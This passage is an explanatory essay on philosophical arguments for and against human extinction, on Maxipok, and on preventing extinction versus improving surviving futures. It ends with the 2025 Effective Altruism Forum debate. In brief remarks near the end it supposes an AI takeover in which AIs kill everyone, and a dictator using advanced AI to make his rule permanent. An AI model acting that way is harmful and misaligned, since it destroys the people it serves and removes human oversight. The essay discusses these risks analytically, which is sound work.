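Other people think humans should die out because of what we do to other species. The philosopher Todd May wrote in 2018 that there is "too much torment wreaked upon too many animals", and that the torment will probably increase. He concluded that we should take seriously the idea that human extinction would be morally desirable. Benatar similarly argues that people have a duty not to create new members of a species that causes so much pain and death. In 2007 American farms alone produced nearly 9 billion chickens for meat, many of which grew too heavy to stand for much of the day.

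The most direct reply is that people could stop farming animals this way without dying out. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think farming will more likely than not shrink substantially or end, because moral concern for animals may spread and substitutes for meat may become cheaper, but they note that the amount of meat eaten per person has risen for more than fifty years. If that trend continued on other planets, the case for extinction would be stronger than May's. If farming ends, the harm would be only temporary and would have to be weighed against the rest of humanity's future.

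The argument also depends on what would happen to wild animals if humans went extinct. Mogensen cites research from 2014 and 2015 finding that populations of land vertebrates had fallen by an average of 28% in forty years, and those of marine vertebrates by 22%. If wild animals have good lives, that decline is a further reason to think the world would be better without people. But if most of them have short lives full of hunger and fear, human extinction would let their numbers recover and so increase suffering. Researchers disagree about which is true, and the answer could easily differ between an elephant and a newly hatched fish.

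Another reply concerns how to add up lives. On some versions of the total view that Mogensen discusses, the best human lives contain higher goods, such as artistic creation or understanding, that no number of slightly bad lives can outweigh. If a chicken's life is only slightly bad, even billions of them would not make human extinction desirable. The agricultural economists Bailey Norwood and Jayson Lusk even doubt that chickens raised for meat have bad lives overall. But someone who thinks these birds suffer severely will find neither reply convincing. It is also hard to accept that one great artist can justify any number of slightly miserable animals.

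### A future duty to end the species

Handfield thinks that humanity should probably bring itself to an end one day, though not for a very long time. In his model, each generation's wellbeing comes from private goods, such as health and pleasure, which it produces and enjoys itself, and shared goods, which it gains when later generations carry on its projects. If there are *n* generations in all, a generation's wellbeing is *p* + *s*(*n*), where *p* is its private goods and *s*(*n*) is its shared goods.

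The two sources can conflict. Suppose each person in one generation gains 5 units if a next generation exists to continue their work, but conditions have become so harsh that each life in the next generation would be worth −30. If the generations are the same size, having children benefits the parents but makes the world worse overall. Handfield calls such a conflict tragic because the parents have strong personal reasons to continue and impartial reasons to stop.

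This duty arises only when every later generation would almost certainly face grim conditions. A few bad generations are not enough, because as long as later people might flourish, their good lives could outweigh the bad ones in between. Handfield thinks the duty will arise if humanity lasts long enough, because the Sun will eventually make Earth uninhabitable, other stars will also die, and in the end too little usable energy will remain for anyone to live well. He warns that people may then be reluctant to recognise that it is time for humanity to end.

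Physics alone does not support the prediction that the last generations will be wretched. If energy runs down slowly, people can have fewer children, so each person still has enough. A thousand people around the last warm star might live as well as a billion did before them. If they then chose to have no children, they would be doing what Handfield recommends, but it would be much less tragic than he expects. In any case, his argument gives no reason to end humanity while a good future is still possible.

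### Why none of this justifies killing

The view that the world would be better without people does not imply that anyone may kill them. Most moral theories forbid some acts that would have good results. For example, a surgeon may not kill a healthy patient and use the organs to save five others, even if it is better for five people to survive than one. Benatar's argument is also about starting lives, and people who are already alive have an interest in continuing to live that people who never exist do not have. On an equivalence view, extinction brought about by killing would be terrible because of the killing.

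The Center for Reducing Suffering separates the two questions with a case of voluntary extinction, in which nobody wants children and nobody is killed. Someone can find this ending acceptable and still condemn any ending that people have not chosen. The philosopher Simon Knutsson thinks it is fine to argue that people ought to stop having children and so let humanity die out, but says nobody should advocate or engage in violence.

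Even someone who judged actions only by their results would have good reason to reject violence. Disasters that kill billions are much more likely than disasters that kill everyone, so an attempt to end humanity would probably leave survivors in a poorer and more brutal world. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh argue that violent attempts would therefore raise the risk of the long, miserable future they were meant to prevent. A peaceful attempt would require everyone to agree, and Les Knight, the founder of the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement, is resigned to failure.

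The arguments for extinction are also far from certain, and extinction could not be undone if they turned out to be wrong. In an interview with Qureshi and Wiblin recorded in December 2025, Mogensen took several of these arguments seriously but concluded that we should remain committed to humanity's survival.

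## Preventing extinction compared with improving the futures in which humans survive

Someone who agrees with Mogensen that humanity should survive may still doubt that survival deserves most of our effort. If humans survive but make poor use of the next billion years, they will lose much of what made survival seem valuable. A trajectory change is a lasting change in how good the future is, given that humanity avoids existential catastrophe. For example, a law protecting conscious machines might prevent suffering for as long as civilisation lasts without making extinction less likely.

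### Bostrom's rule

In "Astronomical Waste", Bostrom wrote that supporters of the total view who are neutral about risk should make reducing existential risk "priority number one, two, three and four". He later proposed Maxipok, a rule of thumb for anyone trying to do good impartially. The rule is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", which is any outcome without an existential catastrophe.

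Maxipok covers more than extinction, since a permanent worldwide tyranny would not be OK either. But it doesn't distinguish among OK outcomes. Suppose extinction is worth 0, and only futures worth less than 10 count as catastrophes. Futures worth 20 and 100 are then both OK, and Maxipok gives us no reason to prefer the one worth 100.

Bostrom recognised that this could be a problem. He wrote that the concept of existential risk is most useful if likely futures fall fairly sharply into two groups, very good and very bad, and less useful if they vary continuously.

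### Two ways to improve the future

*Beyond Existential Risk* includes a formula that separates the two ways an action can improve the long-run future. The formula compares an action *x* with a baseline action *b*, which is to waste the time or money, and gives existential catastrophe a value of 0.

- *P*ₓ is the probability of avoiding catastrophe if we do *x*.
- *K*ₓ is the expected value of the future if we do *x* and avoid catastrophe.
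- *P*_b and *K*_b are the same two quantities for the baseline.

The total gain from doing *x* is then:

(*P*ₓ − *P*_b) × *K*_b + *P*ₓ × (*K*ₓ − *K*_b)

The first term is the action's existential impact, which comes from changing the chance of catastrophe. The second is its trajectory impact, which comes from changing how good the future is if no catastrophe occurs.

In the world-government example from the first section, humanity has a 99% chance of surviving without a world government, and its future is worth 100 if it does. With a world government, survival is certain but the future is worth only 95. The existential impact is (1 − 0.99) × 100 = 1, and the trajectory impact is 1 × (95 − 100) = −5. The world government therefore lowers the expected value of the future by 4, but someone following Maxipok would still choose it because it raises the chance of survival.

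If the world government still lowers the future's value by 5%, it is worth having whenever it removes a risk of more than 5%. If it removed all of Ord's one-in-six risk, it would raise the expected value from about 83 to 95.

A defender of Maxipok has to argue that trajectory impact rarely matters much in the most important decisions. If so, the best actions overall would also be among the best at preventing catastrophe.

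### Are there only two kinds of future?

Maxipok would be a good rule if almost every likely future were either nearly worthless or nearly as good as possible, and nobody could bring about a future in between. Forethought's researchers call this assumption Dichotomy. Suppose every future is worth either 0 to 1 units or 98 to 100 units. Improving a future in the upper group can gain at most 2 units, while raising the chance of reaching that group by ten percentage points gains nearly 10.

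There are three arguments for the assumption, although it seems doubtful at first because a dictator with permanent power could create almost any society he wanted, from the best to the worst.

The first is that societies might converge on what is good. Bostrom suggested that many sufficiently good civilisations would improve over time until they were close to the best possible. If so, a civilisation that had achieved only 1% of the possible value might be bound to reach 90%.

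An immortal dictator might never come to pursue what is good. He could learn what was good and not care, or refuse to listen to moral arguments in case they changed his mind. Free people might also get ethics wrong, or earlier decisions might prevent them from acting on what they had learned.

People might still do more good as they get richer, because each extra dollar they spend on themselves benefits them less. Suppose a woman gets 100 × ln(*x*) units of satisfaction from spending *x* dollars on herself, and 0.001 × *y* from spending *y* dollars on good causes. An extra dollar spent on herself adds about 100/*x*, which falls below 0.001 once she has spent $100,000. She would therefore give away 90% of a million dollars, and 99.99% of a billion. In a rich enough civilisation, people with only a weak wish to do good could use most of their resources for it.

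However, some selfish wishes may never fade, such as the wish to live as long as possible or to own as many galaxies as possible. The wish to be the richest person alive fades for whoever succeeds, but if many people share it, they may compete without limit. People also spend money on what they believe is good, and they may be wrong. For example, they might fill the galaxy with temples to a god who doesn't exist.

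### A limit on value

The second argument is that goodness might have an upper limit, which many civilisations could come close to. Suppose, for example, that the value of the world is 100 × *W*/(*W* + 10), where *W* is total wellbeing. A total of 1 gives a value of about 9, a total of 1,000 gives about 99, and a total of a million gives about 99.999. Once total wellbeing reached 1,000, increasing it further would add little value.

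This argument fails if the limit is so high that most surviving civilisations will fall far short of it, or so low that today's world is already close to it and even survival adds little.

A limit also makes the value of our actions depend on people we could never affect. In the example, if nobody else exists, a human future with 1,000 units of wellbeing is only about 11 times as valuable as one with 1 unit. But if distant aliens have a million units in total, adding 1,000 is about 999 times as valuable as adding 1. Either human future would add much less value if the aliens existed, but aiming for the larger one would be much more important in relative terms. Forethought's researchers find it absurd that ancient societies or distant aliens should affect what we ought to do now.

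Even if there is a limit to how good a future can be, there may be no limit to how bad it can be (see the previous section), so some futures could still be far worse than others.

### If the best is far better than everything else

The third argument is that one use of resources may be vastly better than almost everything else people are likely to do with them. *Beyond Existential Risk* uses the name "valorium" for whatever produces the most value from a given amount of resources. If only pleasure matters, for example, valorium might be the kind of computer that produces the most pleasure per unit of energy. If the argument is right, a civilisation that didn't fill the universe with valorium would achieve almost nothing compared with one that did.

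To judge whether this is true, we need to compare valorium with what people are likely to make, not with random arrangements of matter. Almost all possible arrangements are worthless, but people don't arrange matter at random. Car factories produce cars even though almost no possible arrangement is a working car.

Some people have described experiences far better than ordinary happiness. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love. In one survey, more than half of respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense.

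Some evidence also suggests that pleasure levels off. How intense stimuli such as light and sound feel rises roughly with the logarithm of their physical strength, so each doubling adds about the same amount. Pleasant feelings may follow a similar rule. Both sets of evidence could be right if pleasure levels off within each kind of experience but some kinds are much better than others. For example, holding newborn twins may be less than twice as joyful as holding one baby, but either may be far better than eating ice cream.

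You can test this idea on yourself by imagining a choice between two ways to spend the next ten years. In the first, every moment is as good as the best moments of your life so far. In the second, you have three days of the best experience possible, and the rest is neutral. Three days is slightly less than a thousandth of ten years, so if you prefer the first option, you probably don't think the best possible experience is thousands of times better than the best you have had.

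It is hard to imagine an experience that no human brain can have, so you could be wrong about how good it would be. Comparing uses of resources is even harder if things other than pleasure matter, such as knowledge or beauty. Forethought's researchers are therefore undecided about whether the best uses are far better than the rest.

### Why there may be futures in between

Even if valorium is far better than everything else, different groups may control different parts of space. Suppose one group has 30% of the stars and devotes them to valorium, while the others produce almost nothing of value. The future then achieves about 30% of the possible value. Increasing the group's share to 31% would add about one percentage point, even though it would not prevent a catastrophe.

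The same problem arises if only some societies converge on what is good. It is less serious if value has an upper limit, because those societies might come close to that limit with a small share of the stars. But the others could still make the future much worse by using their shares to create suffering.

We are also uncertain about all three arguments. If futures might fall into two groups but might instead vary continuously, we have reason to consider trajectory changes as well as catastrophes. A defender of Maxipok could reply that we should act as if valorium exists, because much more value is at stake if it does.

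That reply leads to a familiar problem with tiny probabilities. Suppose we think there is a 10% chance that valorium is a thousand times better than ordinary uses of resources and a 1% chance that it is a hundred thousand times better. The second possibility is ten times less likely, but if it makes the stakes a hundred times larger, it matters ten times as much. A still less likely possibility with even larger stakes could matter more than both, and there is no obvious place to stop.

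These objections seriously weaken the case for assuming only two kinds of future. But they don't show that anyone can reliably make the future better, and Maxipok could still be a useful rule if hardly anyone can.

### How much room there is for improvement

*Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025), a series of essays, some co-written with Fin Moorhouse, compares the aims of increasing "Surviving" and increasing "Flourishing". "Surviving" (*P* in the formula above) is the probability of avoiding a near-total loss of value this century, whether through extinction or another existential catastrophe. "Flourishing" (*K*) is the expected value of the future if we avoid such a loss, as a percentage of the value of the best feasible future. MacAskill and Moorhouse define the best feasible future as one better than 99.99% of possible futures, weighted by probability.

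In the main example, humanity has an 80% chance of surviving, and a future in which it survives is worth 10% of the best feasible one. Making survival certain would add 20% × 10% = 2% of the best future's value. Making every future in which humanity survives as good as possible would add 80% × 90% = 72%, or 36 times as much. These numbers are close to MacAskill's own views.

The first three rows of the table use his examples. The last two use more optimistic assumptions about how well humanity will do if it survives.

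| Chance of surviving | Value of a surviving future | Gain from making survival certain | Gain from making surviving futures as good as possible | Second gain divided by first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10% | 2% | 72% | 36 |
| 95% | 5% | 0.25% | 90.25% | 361 |
| 99% | 1% | 0.01% | 98.01% | 9,801 |
| 80% | 80% | 16% | 16% | 1 |
| 80% | 95% | 19% | 4% | 0.2 |

Improvements can be valuable even if the future falls short of perfect. In the first row, raising the value of surviving futures from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as removing every risk to survival, since 80% × 12.5% = 100% × 10%.

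MacAskill also points out that a world that needs saving may have worse prospects than one that doesn't. For example, suppose humanity is equally likely to be careful or reckless. If it is careful, it will certainly survive, and its future will be worth 13% of the best possible future. If it is reckless, it has a 40% chance of destroying itself, and its future will be worth only 5% if it survives. The overall chance of survival is still 80%, and surviving futures are still worth 10% on average. But removing the risk gains only 0.5 × 40% × 5% = 1%, half as much as before, because it only saves futures in which humanity is reckless.

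The 10% estimate is probably the most important number. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that a near-best future is a narrow target and that people are unlikely to reach it by default. Their low estimate is easier to accept if value keeps rising in proportion to the number of happy people, because then a civilisation that never leaves the solar system achieves almost none of the possible value.

MacAskill expressed doubts about that assumption in *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (Tremlett, 2025), a written discussion held on the Effective Altruism Forum in March 2025. His example, like the one in the previous section, compares a certain good future with a gamble. If value is proportional to size, a 10% chance of a society 20 times as large and a 90% chance of extinction are together worth twice as much as a certain, happy society that stays in the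 solar system. MacAskill thought taking that gamble would be problematic, but he added that theories on which extra people matter less also have serious problems. If one of those theories is right, though, the solar-system society might already be close to the best possible future, and a future in which humans survive could be worth much more than 10% of the best one.

### Whether improvements would last

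The good an extra dollar does depends on both the size of the possible gain and how much of that gain the dollar can achieve. In MacAskill's main example, there is 36 times as much to gain from improving the futures in which humans survive as from making survival certain. But if a million dollars spent on survival would close one billionth of the gap in survival, and the same amount spent on flourishing would close less than 1/36 of a billionth of the gap in flourishing, spending it on survival does more good. MacAskill considers this the strongest objection to his view. He thinks the two kinds of work are of roughly similar priority, and isn't confident that improving surviving futures comes first.

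*Minimal and Expansive Longtermism* (Greaves and Tarsney 2023) explains why improving the futures in which humans survive may be much harder than preventing extinction. Preventing extinction keeps the world out of a state it could never leave, but there is no comparably clear reason to expect an improvement in moral values or political institutions to last. Enormous numbers of talented people have also been trying to change values and institutions for thousands of years, often in opposite directions.

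The very long-run benefit of trying to improve values and institutions is also nearly impossible to estimate objectively. Greaves and Tarsney suggest that we might start by assuming that any one choice hardly changes the odds of different long-run futures, and depart only slightly from that assumption when the evidence is weak. But they acknowledge that the case against such efforts relies on equally subjective probabilities, and they remain very uncertain.

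Mogensen raised a similar worry in Tremlett's symposium. He thought that attempts to improve values and institutions were much more likely than attempts to prevent extinction to lose their effect over time, unless something soon made those values and institutions permanent. MacAskill replied that such lock-in was quite a bit more likely this century than extinction. Mogensen's gut reaction was that extinction was at least as likely, though he said he had not thought about it much.

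Suppose a reform would make civilisation 1% better for as long as it lasted, and has a 20% chance of becoming permanent. If it otherwise fades quickly, its expected benefit is about 0.2% of the future's value, as much as reducing extinction risk by 0.2 percentage points. If it has only a 1% chance of becoming permanent, its expected benefit is a twentieth as large.

Lock-in might happen through the machine-enforced institutions that Greaves and MacAskill describe, or when people settle space. *Beyond Existential Risk* suggests that even a much stronger enemy might be unable to capture a distant star system. Attackers would have to hit targets many light years away, while defenders could hide behind clouds of dust or threaten to destroy whatever the attackers wanted. Whoever first settled a system might control it indefinitely, so the initial division of space could matter for billions of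 years. This is highly speculative, since there has never been a war between star systems to learn from.

A temporary change could also matter if it led to a permanent one. A dictator might use ten years in power to secure another twenty, and then use advanced AI to make his rule permanent. Protecting democracy before such technology exists could therefore have a lasting effect, even if democratic institutions would not normally last thousands of years.

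Someone who thinks that only the end of civilisation has lasting effects should try to preserve any civilisation that humans started, whoever runs it, rather than follow Maxipok. Preventing an AI takeover might then do little for the long run, because the AIs could continue a civilisation after killing everyone. Most people who worry about AI takeover would reject that conclusion, but then they have to accept that the kind of civilisation that survives can also have lasting effects.

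### Agreement about what to prevent

People can agree more easily on what counts as preventing extinction than on what would make the future better. A socialist and a libertarian can both support a search for dangerous asteroids while disagreeing about what people should do if they survive. If either tried to make their values permanent, the other would have good reason to object. At Tremlett's symposium, the researcher Tyler John described trajectory changes as "just longterm power grabs by people with a certain set of values". He called it a cynical and oversimplified description, but said it was roughly his view.

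Some ways of improving the future avoid choosing values for later generations. MacAskill favours working towards "viatopia", a state from which society can guide itself towards a near-best future, whatever that turns out to be. Such a society would probably have little existential risk, many different moral views and careful ways to make major decisions. People could also put expiry dates on important treaties or temporarily ban claims to other star systems. These measures are meant to keep options open, but someone who thinks they already know the right values may see the delay as a loss.

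Broad agreement makes it easier to find allies, but it may also make extra help less necessary. MacAskill pointed out in the symposium that American officials value reductions in the risk of death at about $10 million per life saved. At that rate, reducing everyone's risk by 0.1 percentage points is worth $10,000 per person, or more than $1 trillion nationally. He did not expect the government to spend that much, but he took the figure as a sign of how strongly people would support prevention once they recognised the danger. By contrast, hardly anyone now cares how people will use resources outside the solar system.

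Tremlett doubted that the figure could show this, because officials designed it for much smaller decisions. People can also want something very much and still leave others to pay for it.

MacAskill was more optimistic about neglected work. He recalled that a decade earlier he had been very sceptical about preventing AI takeover because it seemed so difficult, and few organisations worked on the problem. By 2025 dozens did. Research on trajectory changes might develop in the same way, but this example is weak evidence that it will, because people tend to remember the fields that succeeded.

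### The 2025 Forum debate

The symposium was part of *Existential Choices Debate Week*, which the Effective Altruism Forum held from 17 to 23 March 2025. Users debated whether, on the margin, it was better to reduce the chance of our extinction or to increase the value of futures in which we survive. "On the margin" means the question was where the next person or dollar would do the most good, not which aim should receive all the money.

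The word "our" referred to intelligent life from Earth, including digital minds, so it was unclear how to count an AI that killed everyone. In *Clarifying "Extinction"*, MacAskill warned that people would confuse different senses of "extinction". In the symposium, Moorhouse put the chance of extinction this century at much less than 1%, partly because an AI that killed humanity would itself survive. Greg Colbourn, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, put it at about 90% without a worldwide ban on developing superintelligence. He thought a hostile AI would destroy all other life and probably would not itself matter morally.

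Two people with the same fear of AI could therefore answer the question differently. If machines that replace us count as survivors, giving them better goals improves the future, but if only conscious beings count and the machines are unconscious, the same work prevents extinction.

The forum user jackva objected in *jackva's quick takes* that the debate had little practical value because few projects clearly serve one aim rather than the other. For example, preventing a war between great powers could both reduce the risk of extinction and leave the survivors with better institutions. The choice matters more to a donor deciding between a search for asteroids and a campaign for the rights of conscious machines, or to governments considering a world government that would make people safer but less free.
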